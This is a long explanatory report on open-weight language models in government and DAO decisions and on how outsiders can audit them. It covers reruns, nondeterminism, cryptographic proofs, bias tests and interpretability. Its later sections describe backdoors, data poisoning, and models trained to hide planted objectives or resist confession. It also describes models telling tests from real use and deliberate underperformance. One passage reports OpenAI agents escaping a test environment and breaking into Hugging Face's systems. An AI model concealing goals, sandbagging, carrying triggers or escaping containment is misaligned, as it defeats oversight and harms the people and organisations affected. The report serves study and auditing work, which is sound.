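# Open-weight AI models in high-stakes public decisions, and the misuse risks of publishing them

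## What are open-weight models, and which public decisions already use them?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights (its trained parameters) anyone can download, run and alter. The open-weight models that government offices use are mostly large language models, which produce text by predicting it piece by piece. Meta published its Llama models this way, and the Chinese company DeepSeek does the same with its own models. Outsiders can use a closed model, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, only through a service run by its developer or a licensed host.

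Public bodies have begun to use both kinds of model in work that affects people's jobs, penalties and money. Open weights are attractive there because people outside the office can obtain the same model and test it. But people who want to manipulate the office's decisions can do the same, and others could use the model to write propaganda cheaply.

### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

Weights are the numbers a language model uses to predict text. The model converts the text it receives into numbers, multiplies them by its weights through many layers, and produces a probability for every possible next piece of text. During training, a program runs the model on a vast body of text, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After training, the weights hold what the model has learned, and they are stored in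 files that people can copy like any others. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about 140 gigabytes, which is too much for an office PC to run but manageable for one well-equipped server.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new examples to change how it behaves. It needs far less data and computing than the original training, and the change lasts because it alters the weights themselves. A prosecutor's office might fine-tune a model on old case files so that its drafts read like a prosecutor's. Much of a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes from developers fine-tuning it on examples of refusal, and a developer's service usually adds filters that check inputs and outputs. The trained refusals and the filters are together called the model's safeguards. Someone who downloads the weights doesn't get the filters, which run on the developer's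 servers, and can undo the refusals with more fine-tuning.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data accidentally weakened a model's safeguards. (They wrote it for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that has open models and so a stake in the practice.) An agency that adapts a model to its own files should therefore retest the model's behaviour, even if the developer tested the original thoroughly.

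Where a model runs matters as much as who made it. An office that uses a developer's service sends its text to outside machines. The developer can watch for abuse and correct a fault for every customer at once, but it can also change or withdraw the model at any time. An office that runs a downloaded model on its own machines keeps its text in-house and decides when the model changes. It also has to install any repairs itself, and Tse and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees that people who run open-weight models will do so. An office can also use an open-weight model on somebody else's cloud, but it then depends on the host, even though anyone may download the model.

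People often loosely call all of these models "open source". Most releases leave out the training data and training code, so Tse and colleagues reserve the term "open-weight" for them and treat openness as a spectrum. Someone who has only the weights can ask the model anything, as often as they like, and inspect the numbers inside it while it answers, but they cannot look up what it learned from or repeat the training to check whether the developer described it honestly. Documentation, code and data each fill part of that gap. Switzerland's Apertus, which two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025, is near the most open end of the spectrum because they published its training code and data recipe alongside the weights.

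A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can undo the release. Taking the files off a website doesn't remove the copies other people have downloaded, including altered ones. A developer who later finds a serious flaw can publish a better version and ask people to switch.

### Three roles for a model

In this report, a high-stakes governance decision is one made by a public body or a self-governing organisation that affects people's rights, money or votes. The definition applies regardless of how much of the decision the model makes. In clerical sorting, the model sorts items into groups for someone to process. In drafting or advising, it writes a text or suggests a figure, which an official then adopts, changes or drops. In deciding, its output takes effect without anyone approving the individual case.

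*Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, guidance from the Office of Personnel Management, the U.S. federal government's human resources agency, sets requirements based on whether an AI system's output serves as "a principal basis for" an agency's decision. If it does, the agency must follow minimum risk management practices or apply for a waiver. If the agency can show that it does not, the use no longer counts as high-impact. This gives agencies an evident incentive to describe a system as a mere aid.

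A decision aid can strongly influence the decision. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China* (2025), an overview of AI in Chinese criminal justice, describes a platform at the High People's Court of Jiangsu province that compares a judge's sentence with a predicted one and raises a warning when the gap passes a fixed threshold. The judge still decides, but a judge who departs from the prediction probably expects to have to explain why. The platform may well not run on an open-weight model, but the pressure on judges would be the same if it did.

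### Sorting resignations in Washington

In January 2025 the new US administration invited federal employees to resign by replying to an email with the word "resign". The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, worked inside the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) and used Meta's Llama 2 to analyse the replies, according to Mezha's *DOGE used Meta AI instead of Grok to analyze government officials' letters*. The team ran the model locally, so it did not send the replies over the internet. Grok, the model from Musk's own company, was available only as a closed service at the time. This account rests on reporting by a single outlet, the magazine Wired.

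This is clerical sorting, but a reply put in the wrong pile could start an employee's departure by mistake or lose an acceptance that the employee meant. OPM's *Original Email to Employees* reserved replies "for the exclusive use of accepting" the offer and said that OPM would not review or forward any others. Somebody or something still had to separate acceptances from questions, jokes and abuse. As a check, a resignation produced a confirmation email, and the human resources department of the employee's own agency then got in touch. The reporting gives no error rate for the model, so it is hard to tell how many mistakes this check had to catch.

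Llama 2 was also an old model by then. Meta had released it in July 2023 and several successors since. A closed service would probably have moved its customers to a newer model, but downloaded weights work for as long as someone keeps a copy.

In February, staff received a second email with a request for weekly five-point reports. Many employees believed that Llama 2 was processing these reports too, but Mezha notes that Wired could not confirm it.

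The case does not show that the US government has settled on open weights. Fortune (2025) reported that the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, gave about 1,500 staff a chatbot called GSAi for general tasks after a pilot with around 150. Mezha lists both Meta's and Anthropic's models as its basis, so the same chatbot used open and closed models. By September, OPM was giving its employees ChatGPT. When a reporter asked OPM's director, Scott Kupor, for his favourite use of AI at the agency, he said, "We're barely doing anything", according to Government Executive (2025).

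### Drafting and advising in China

Adoption in China was much broader. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and by early March, 72 provincial and city governments had fully deployed DeepSeek, according to a count by the Chinese think tank Zhiding cited in *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome, 2025). The central government had not announced that it had done the same. The count treats a government with a website chatbot the same as one that uses the model to draft penalties. Many of the uses Thome describes are front-desk services, such as a helper for registering a business in Beijing, or a chatbot and a smarter complaints hotline in Guiyang. The stakes are higher in Guiyang's emergency dispatch system, which can recommend first aid.

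Legal uses bear more directly on people's rights. People in China who object to an official act can ask another authority to review it, a process called administrative reconsideration. The justice bureau of Zhanjiang, a city in Guangdong, connected DeepSeek to its systems and reported that it produced reconsideration decisions 80% more efficiently, according to *DeepSeek empowers judicial administration system* (2025), an article in the state newspaper Global Times. The bureau also reported that the system automated 75% of the work on legal compliance opinions and correctly identified the point in dispute in 85% of cases.

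These figures come from the bureau itself, and nobody outside it appears to have checked them. Most of them measure speed. The exception is the 85%, which means that the system missed what the parties were arguing about in roughly one case in seven. The figures don't show whether officials caught those mistakes before the decisions went out.

Reviewers in the Zhanhua district of Binzhou, in Shandong, instead write the decision themselves, black out private details, and give the draft to DeepSeek, which comments on its logic, legal basis and conclusion. They then compare those comments with a manual review. The redaction suggests that the text is sent outside the office. If so, the reviewers are using an open-weight model much as they would use a closed one. This is still the more cautious of the two designs, because the official forms a view before seeing the model's output.

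The prosecutors' office of Jinghai district, in Tianjin, installed a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 on its own server and trained it on case data. In dangerous driving cases, the system compares the file with earlier ones and proposes a range for the sentence and the fine, which prosecutors use as a reference. Global Times describes both training the model and building databases for it, so it is not clear how much of the adaptation changed the weights and how much consists of looking up similar cases.

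DeepSeek's full R1 model has 671 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter version that the company published under the same name is one of Meta's Llama models, which DeepSeek fine-tuned on text generated by R1. The Jinghai office was therefore very likely using an American model that a Chinese company had retrained and the prosecutors had then adapted again. Nothing about this was improper, and open weights are meant to allow this kind of reuse. But anyone who wanted to know why the system proposed a particular fine would have to examine three rounds of training by three organisations, only one of which answers to the court.

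Shenzhen's Futian district introduced 70 AI "public servants" that cover 240 administrative processes, including drafting administrative penalties from records of case discussions, according to Sixth Tone's *As DeepSeek Expands, China's Cities Roll Out 'AI Public Servants'*. The district says that drafting now takes minutes instead of five days, and that the share of public requests it categorizes correctly rose from 70% to 95%. Each system has a named human guardian who answers for its errors. This makes clear who is responsible, but not whether the guardian reads each draft carefully. A guardian is unlikely to give a draft produced in minutes as much attention as it got when drafting took five days.

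Chinese officials describe these tools as aids to human decision-makers. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice found the same description used across police, prosecutors and courts, and found that prosecutors and judges can reject the punishments suggested by one widely used sentencing system. It also found that training in these tools varies by region and is generally optional. China had sentencing software long before DeepSeek, starting with a district court in Shandong in 2006. The new development is cheap general-purpose models that a district office can install in weeks.

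Europe also has drafting tools like these. France's interministerial digital directorate built its Albert assistants for civil servants on open-weight models. These assistants have an advisory role.

### Voting in DAOs

The closest examples of software that makes decisions itself are outside government, in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). Members of a DAO vote on rules and spending recorded on a blockchain, the shared public ledger that cryptocurrencies run on. They usually vote with tokens, and more tokens generally mean more votes. Some DAOs control treasuries worth hundreds of millions of dollars, yet turnout is often well below 10% of eligible members because proposals are long, technical and frequent.

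This makes it appealing to hand the job to AI. *QOC DAO* (2025) outlines a plan with three stages. People first score proposals against agreed criteria, then AI agents do the scoring while people keep the final say, and finally the agents both score and decide. According to *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, a critical post by BeTrueCore, the Ethereum blockchain co-founder suggested in February 2026 that personal AI agents could learn from members' past actions and vote for them.

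*DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) tested such an agent on 3,383 proposals from eight DAOs after the real voting had ended. For each proposal, the system collected the text and options, the forum discussion, how the votes had come in over time, and movements in the token's price. A language model then had to choose the option that would best serve the organisation's long-term growth and give its reasons. The model was OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, which is closed, so the study is relevant to AI voting in general but offers no direct evidence about open-weight models.

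The agent chose the winning option 92.5% of the time, while human voters who had cast at least five votes did so 76.6% of the time on average. When Capponi and colleagues withheld the running tallies and the discussion from the agent, this rate fell by less than a percentage point, which suggests that the agent was not simply following the count.

The main explanation is that votes in decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) are seldom close. In these proposals, the winning option took 94% of the voting power on average. Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier (2026), in *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance*, examined 127,281 proposals and found that options the proposal's author had voted for received a share of the voting power 58.8 percentage points higher than otherwise similar options. An agent that always voted with the proposal's author would therefore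 have appeared to have good judgment.

The breakdown in *DAO-AI* fits this. Three quarters of the proposals offered two options and called for a change. On these, the agent matched the outcome 99.1% of the time and human voters 94.3%. On two-option proposals that called for no change, the agent matched it 63.7% of the time and human voters 61.2%. Weighting the human figures by the number of proposals in each group gives an average of about 88%, so much of the agent's apparent lead over human voters depends on how the average is calculated.

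A delegate matters most when a vote is close. In the 156 cases where the winning option had 60% of the voting power or less, the agent picked the winner 54.2% of the time. It agreed with 67% of the individual voters in those cases but with only 45% of the voting power, so it sided more with the many small holders than with the few large ones. Members would disagree about whether this is an error or an improvement.

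Matching the outcome is a strange measure of a good decision. Capponi and colleagues also looked at whether the token's price rose afterwards. It rose after 46% to 52% of the agent's choices in three of their four groups of proposals and after 32% in the fourth, compared with 46% to 48% across the groups for the options the DAOs adopted. Price moves over a few days are weak evidence of a decision's quality, and most of these rates are close to chance. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of AI agents on blockchains, calls the study the most systematic evaluation to date and takes it as a sign that current models can approximate the median voter, which seems right for lopsided votes.

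AI agents have also cast votes that counted. In September 2024 the DAO of Arbitrum, an Ethereum network, lent the voting power of 7 million of its ARB tokens for a year to a pool meant to draw in small holders. Event Horizon, which ran the pool, admitted that it attracted only 10 to 15 voters per proposal in its first six months. Event Horizon then let users answer a few questions and have an agent vote for them. Within two weeks it had about 150 agents, each with the voting power of about 43,000 ARB. It did not name the model, so the agents may or may not have run on an open-weight one.

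L2BEAT, a delegate that had supported the original plan, objected that the DAO had never approved voting by AI. In May 2025 it asked members whether to keep the delegation, cut it to 100,000 ARB or end it. Areta, another delegate, voted for the cut. Event Horizon offered to abstain from any contentious vote that its pool was likely to decide. This would have made the experiment safe by keeping the agents out of the kind of vote on which *DAO-AI* found its own agent weakest.

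Not every such body has AI delegates on its agenda. House of Stake, which governs the economic side of another blockchain network, NEAR, does not mention them in its roadmap for April to December 2026. It is pausing even the human delegates it had formally endorsed, partly because only 139 of the 425 addresses that had locked up tokens to vote delegated their voting power. Token holders who prefer to vote for themselves may be slow to delegate to AI.

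In the documented government uses of open-weight models, an official still signs off on the decision, but may have reviewed it closely or hardly at all. If a driver in Jinghai thinks a proposed fine is too high, their lawyer can download the model that DeepSeek published, but not the copy that the prosecutors retrained or the case files they used. One question is whether the driver has reason to trust a decision made with such a model. Another is what else people can do with the published model, since anyone can download it and retrain it as they please.

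## What can outsiders check when the weights are published?

How much an outsider, such as the driver's lawyer in Jinghai, can learn from published weights depends on whether they want to rerun one decision, confirm which model made it, test the model for bias on many cases, or inspect its internal activity. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) treats access to an AI system, assessment of it and verification of claims about it as separate capacities. An outsider can easily have access without being able to assess the system or verify claims about it.

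Auditors have white-box access when they can inspect a model's weights and internal activity, and black-box access when they can only send inputs and read outputs. Published weights give everyone white-box access to the model, but the model is only part of the system an office runs. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) explains that an organisation deploying somebody else's model typically holds the prompts, the logs and the stored documents that the system looks up.

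| What the outsider wants to do | Are the weights necessary? | What else they need |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun one decision | Yes, unless a service still offers exactly the same version | The prompt, the case file, the settings, the software and anything the system looked up |
| Confirm which model ran | Yes for comparing outputs; no for secure hardware or some cryptographic proofs | Outputs from the agency's own system, or a signed record or proof of the run |
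| Test for bias | No, queries are enough | Many realistic cases and the agency's prompt |
| Inspect internal activity | Yes, unless the developer gives access privately | Tools for reading it and, ideally, the training data |

### Rerunning a refused claim

Suppose an agency uses an open-weight model to draft decisions on housing benefit. In January it publishes hashes of the weights, the prompt and the settings. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different hash, and constructing another file with the same hash is impractical.

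In March the agency refuses a woman's claim because her savings are over the limit. To rerun her case, she needs the prompt, the settings and her case file as well as the hashes, because nobody can recover the text from a hash. Once she has them, her adviser downloads the weights, confirms that all the hashes match those from January, rents a server, and runs the case with randomness switched off. The model produces the same refusal in the same words.

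The match proves that this model, given this prompt and this file, produces this text. The agency did not make up the reasoning after she complained, and it gave her the same prompt it committed to in January. If the refusal is several hundred words long, the match is also good evidence that the agency ran this model, because another model would almost certainly have phrased something differently. If it is only the word "refuse", the match is poor evidence of that, because many other models would have given the same answer.

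If the file lists an applicant's savings incorrectly, the model will repeat the mistake every time anyone reruns it. A rerun that matches the original output doesn't show that the refusal was lawful, that an official read the draft, or that someone with the same savings and a different surname would have received the same letter. The agency could also have run the case five times with slightly different summaries of her finances and kept the refusal. To rule that out, it would have to log every run and publish a hash of the log before anybody complains.

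A rerun also depends on details that agencies rarely publish. *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (2026), a study of models that approximate power-grid calculations, lists what its audit required besides the trained weights: the exact preprocessing, the order of the input columns, and a working path from a documented case file to the final output. Similarly, a benefits claimant would need the software that turns scanned letters into text and the rule for shortening long files. If the system also looks up similar past claims, as the one in Jinghai may do, the claimant would need those too, but they contain other people's private details.

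### Why an honest rerun can fail

The same model can give different answers to the same input, even on the agency's own server, so an approval from the adviser's run would not have proved that the agency cheated.

A language model's software normally chooses each next piece of text, called a token, at random, with more likely tokens chosen more often. At a setting called temperature 0, it always chooses the most likely token, so the same prompt should produce the same output every time. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines gave an open-weight Qwen model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

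The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 was too small to register. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip splits up its additions. The answer to one request therefore depends slightly on how busy the server was. He and colleagues found that processors finishing in an unpredictable order do not contribute to the variation in the ordinary running of a language model, though engineers often blame them.

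These differences are tiny, and they change the text only where two tokens are almost equally likely. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Once two answers differ by one token, the model continues from different text, so they can drift further apart.

In the housing claim, rounding is most likely to flip the outcome when the model was close to undecided, and people probably contest borderline refusals more than clear ones. An agency could record each token's probability when it made the decision. If approval and refusal were nearly tied, a mismatch would not suggest fraud, but the claimant would have a good argument that a person should decide.

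The problem can be fixed by making the chip add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When He and colleagues did this, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one. A different chip or software version can still change the result, so the agency would need to say which it used, and the adviser would need to rent the same kind of machine.

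### Proving which model ran

An agency that rents an open-weight model from a cloud host may not know for certain which model it is using, because the host can save money by running a smaller model or rounding the weights more coarsely. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites earlier research in which a third of the audited Llama services deviated from the reference weights.

The easiest check is statistical. An auditor sends prompts to the service and uses a trusted copy of the weights to calculate how probable each reply would be if the service ran the model it names. Too many improbable replies suggest a substitute. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a version that needs only the returned text and allows for legitimate differences in settings. On 26 services that ran the model they named, it raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. When a tenth of the replies came from another model, it caught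 the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. Published weights help here because outsiders usually cannot calculate these probabilities for a closed model.

The method tests a service over many requests, so it can't establish what happened to one claim in March. Outsiders also can't normally send requests to a benefits office's internal system. To make a single decision checkable, the agency has to produce evidence at the time it runs the model.

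Secure hardware is one way to do this. A chip with a sealed area records which program and weights it has loaded and signs the record with a key that the manufacturer built in, and the claimant checks the signature. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes this approach as fast, but the claimant has to trust the chip's maker and trust that nobody has found a way into the sealed area.

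A cryptographic proof removes the need for that trust. The agency first publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a hash. When the agency runs the model, it produces a file showing that every multiplication and rounding step followed from those weights and the prompt. Anyone with the file can check it without repeating the whole computation, and a false proof has a negligible chance of passing.

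Until recently, proving a model's run was far too slow for routine use. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. *Sable* (Solberg, November 2026) reported proving a run of 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words, on a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on a single graphics chip. The proof took 41 to 50 times as long as the run itself and cost 6.4 cents at public prices. An agency that proved 100,000 refusals of that length a year would spend about $6,400 on computing. A run of 16,384 tokens took 398 seconds to prove, which would cost about 28 cents at the same rate.

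The main obstacle is therefore now the need to convert the model, rather than money. Sable can only produce proofs for a version of the model that does all its arithmetic in whole numbers, and the agency has to use that version for its real decisions. On a standard test text, the whole-number version of the 32-billion-parameter model had the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Two newer models, once converted, scored within two points of their originals on a general knowledge test and a mathematics test. The agency would have to repeat its bias tests on the converted model, but the claimant's rerun would no longer fail because of rounding, since whole-number arithmetic gives the same result on every machine.

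Each proof is also more than 100 megabytes and leaks some information about the computation behind it. The leak matters little if the weights are already public, but Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reveal secret weights. If the agency proves several claims in one batch, everyone who checks the proof can learn the contents of all of them, so the agency would have to prove private case files one at a time.

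Runs of closed models can be proved too. Solberg describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that hides the weights and has proved runs of a model with 400 billion parameters, at about 111 tokens a second on one chip. By default, each proof covers only one token of the reply, while Sable's proofs cover the whole reply. Still, a claimant could in principle hold a proof that a particular model refused her claim, even if no outsider had seen that model.

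### Bias tests need cases more than weights

Suppose a tenants' group suspects that the housing model refuses people with foreign surnames more often. The group could write pairs of claims that differ only in the surname, run them all with the agency's prompt, and compare the refusal rates. It would only need to read the model's replies to do this.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that internal access adds little to such a test. They trained 1,650 small yes-or-no models with different gaps between two groups, and a second network to estimate each gap from between 4 and 100 queries. Using more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 if the second network was large enough to use them. Access to the models' internal layers cut it by 0.01 to 0.03. These models had only five inputs, so the figures won't carry over to a model that reads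 letters and bank statements. The reasoning should still apply, because a gap in refusal rates is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which an auditor can measure without looking inside.

*Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026) reports a similar result with simulated medical records. Liu and Yang trained a small network on data in which many deaths among women farmers over 65 had gone unrecorded, so it underestimated the risk to this group. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could run calculations on the network, identified the group in all six attempts. Across their experiments, querying a network worked as well as having access to its weights. However, an auditor can search a network with 11 inputs quite thoroughly, which isn't possible for a model that reads claimants' letters.

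Published weights make these tests easier to run. The tenants' group can run a million cases on its own machine without asking permission or telling the developer, and nobody can substitute a better-behaved model for the audit. Running the model itself also protects the group from a related trick, in which a developer answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues tested this trick and found that auditors who saw only the final yes or no did no better than chance at detecting it, however many queries they made. Auditors with access to the internal layers did better, but detection was still far from reliable on average.

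Outsiders can still test the wrong thing, because the agency may have retrained its copy of the model and the claims they invent for the test may not resemble real ones. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. A model could do this on anyone's machine. Real case files with the names removed would make a better test, but the agency holds those.

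### Looking inside the model

Researchers try to read the numbers inside a model as it runs for signs of things its replies don't reveal, such as a lie or a hidden aim. This check depends on access to the weights more than any other check does, and the evidence on how much it adds is mixed.

The result that most favours deep access comes from a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a model the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in reward models, which are separate models that score candidate replies, and trained it to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. Those three had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only send queries.

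The teams that succeeded had both the weights and the training data, so this comparison can't show how much the weights alone contributed. It also includes only one team with query access. Someone who downloads DeepSeek's model without its training data has less to work with than the successful teams did, while an Apertus user has access closer to theirs.

Sheshadri and colleagues then ran a much larger comparison. They planted 14 hidden behaviours, from flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's interests, in 56 models and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and finished with ten guesses. It named the behaviour 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool. In that tool, a helper model wrote many varied openings, and the target continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. This didn't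 involve looking inside the model.

Tools that read or altered internal activity did worse. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the group of models where they helped most, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on the models trained most strongly not to confess. The agent often ignored a useful tool or followed a false lead, and it sometimes failed to guess what a good clue meant. Better investigators may therefore get more out of the same tools. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, also finds that current tools of this kind bring no clear gain for auditing agents.

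Publishing the weights makes less difference to outside checks than it may seem, because the most successful methods in *AuditBench* did not use the model's internal activity. They did require control over the exact format of the input, including the freedom to write the start of the model's own reply. Anyone who runs downloaded weights has this control, but closed services don't always allow it. *AuditBench* also cites an experiment in which query access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed in tests.

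A model's internal activity can be very informative when auditors know what they are looking for. Goyal and colleagues trained lie detectors on four open-weight models and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Detectors trained on 3,000 example conversations without internal access averaged 0.90. Those trained on only 100 examples with access to the layer nearest the output averaged 0.92, and access to deeper layers added almost nothing. But detectors with full access averaged only 0.67 on kinds of lies they had not been trained on, even when they scored 0.99 on the kind they had. This drop matters because a public body would want to catch kinds of deception that nobody thought to include in the examples.

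Most of this research also relies on behaviour that researchers planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that methods that succeed at finding planted behaviour may not succeed with behaviour that arises naturally in training. For now, published weights probably help the public more by letting researchers develop these methods than by letting a claimant's lawyer use them. Sheshadri and colleagues built their test models from Meta's and Alibaba's published weights, so they could not have run the study in the same way on closed models.

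### What the prompts and code revealed at Veterans Affairs

In early 2025 the US Department of Veterans Affairs had 30 days to review all its contracts. Sahil Lavingia, an engineer with DOGE, wrote a script that used closed OpenAI models to mark contracts as "munchable", meaning the department could cancel them. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained the prompts and code and reviewed them with experts in AI and government purchasing.

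Outsiders found serious faults without access to the weights. The code passed only the first 10,000 characters of each document to the model, about 2,500 words, so the model judged long contracts on their opening pages. The prompt instructed the model to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, but didn't define core medical services or specify which consultants were necessary. It also instructed the model to extract each contract's value, although a public database already held accurate figures. The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth only thousands.

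The effects were easy to trace. The model marked internet service for VA offices as "munchable" because it was several steps removed from patient care. It also recommended cancelling a contract to maintain ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely, even though it had filled in every field as "not found". Lavingia acknowledged mistakes, and said that VA staff corrected the wrong values and that other people would vet the list before any final decision.

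If OpenAI had published the weights and the VA had kept the script secret, outsiders could have tested the model on contracts for months without learning that it received only the opening pages. The weights would have helped them measure how often the same contract would get a different answer on a second run, even after OpenAI retired the model. But the public knows more about how this closed model judged contracts than about how the open-weight model in Jinghai arrives at a fine.

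### Private inspection instead of publication

Much of the useful evidence lies outside the weights, so a government could keep the model closed and give selected auditors privileged access. They could examine the weights at the developer's office, search the training data, and compare both with the agency's logs and real case files, most of which the public could never see even if the weights were published. These auditors could check more than someone who had only downloaded an open-weight model, and the arrangement would not help people who wanted to misuse the model.

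Limited access may sometimes be enough. The lie detectors got nearly all of their benefit from one layer, which a developer could show to an auditor without handing over the model. Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could bargain over internal access, trading it against more queries or computing power. Developers have reasons to limit access because it can expose trade secrets and personal data.

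A recent inquiry shows how little access outside auditors can get when they have to negotiate for it. After OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. Goyal and colleagues report that they had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. A law could give inspectors stronger powers, but without one, the company under investigation largely decides what they see.

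Private inspection also limits who can examine the model. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that internal teams have the deepest technical access, while outside researchers and users often see behaviour that doesn't come up in controlled tests. The woman whose claim the agency refused could rely on an inspector's general finding that the model was sound, but she could not rerun her own case. An agency could publish the weights, prompt and code and let inspectors see the confidential files. Even then, neither the inspectors nor the public could be sure of finding a behaviour that someone had hidden behind a rare trigger.

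## Can a published model carry a hidden slant or backdoor?

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. If the housing-benefit model recommended approval whenever a claim contained an odd phrase, ordinary tests would miss the backdoor because testers would have no reason to type that phrase. Anyone who knew the phrase could sell it to applicants.

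A slant is a consistent lean in a model's answers. It needs no secret trigger and is often unintended, because models pick up leanings from their training text. An open slant shows on most political questions, so an agency can find it in an afternoon and decide whether it matters for housing claims. A slant limited to certain topics is easier to miss. For example, a model may discuss taxes and elections evenly but repeat a government's official line on Taiwan. An agency that tested it only on housing claims would see nothing wrong, and another department might later get distorted summaries when it used the model on asylum claims from Hong Kong.

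Agencies that download a model inherit any hidden slant or backdoor from whoever trained it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that open-weight models often go through many stages of modification and redistribution, which makes it easier for a single contributor to introduce harmful behaviour. For example, the model in the Jinghai prosecutors' office probably had three trainers in two countries.

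### What the theorem on undetectable backdoors proves

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The model does well on applications the bank set aside for testing. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it work out a tiny change to any application, such as to the last digits of the amount requested, that will get it approved.

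In their definition, an honest training procedure returns a classifier *h*, which labels each input +1 or −1. A dishonest one returns a classifier *g* and a key. Anyone with the key can change an input very slightly so that *g* gives it the opposite label. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can tell *g* from *h* noticeably better than by guessing. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the classifier. A detection method may therefore exist, but it would take too long to run. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, as modern encryption does.

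Goldwasser and colleagues prove two main results. The black-box result is that any classifier can be backdoored so that someone who can query both the original and the backdoored version can't feasibly find even one input on which they differ. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. It doesn't cover someone who can read the weights.

The white-box result shows that even an inspector with the weights and the training data can't detect the backdoor. However, the proof covers only two simple kinds of model: random Fourier features and a type of network with one hidden layer. In both, the training program picks a large set of features at random instead of learning them, and the dishonest trainer interferes only with the random choices.

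The white-box proof does not apply to language models, because they learn the weights in dozens of layers. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether similar backdoors are possible under other popular training methods, and whether their white-box backdoors would survive further training, such as an agency's fine-tuning. The theorem shows that no efficient test can clear every kind of model from an untrusted trainer, but it doesn't show that Llama or DeepSeek could contain a backdoor that no inspector could find.

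One proposed alternative is for the client to check the training itself, including where the random numbers came from. This might work for a bank that hires a company to run a standard training procedure, but not for an agency that downloads a model after training has finished.

A newer result is more encouraging about attackers who can only corrupt some of the training examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) points out that a model which acquires a backdoor from examples must have learned the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could learn the same rule by running the same training. If a rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it by corrupting them. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights were consistent with the proof.

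But the defender needs examples of inputs that do and don't set off the backdoor, and an agency that doesn't suspect anything has no such examples. The proof also doesn't cover a developer who controls the weights directly, so it is more reassuring about an honest developer with contaminated data than about a dishonest one.

### How few poisoned documents are enough

Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of this text, which for a large model would mean an impractical number of documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

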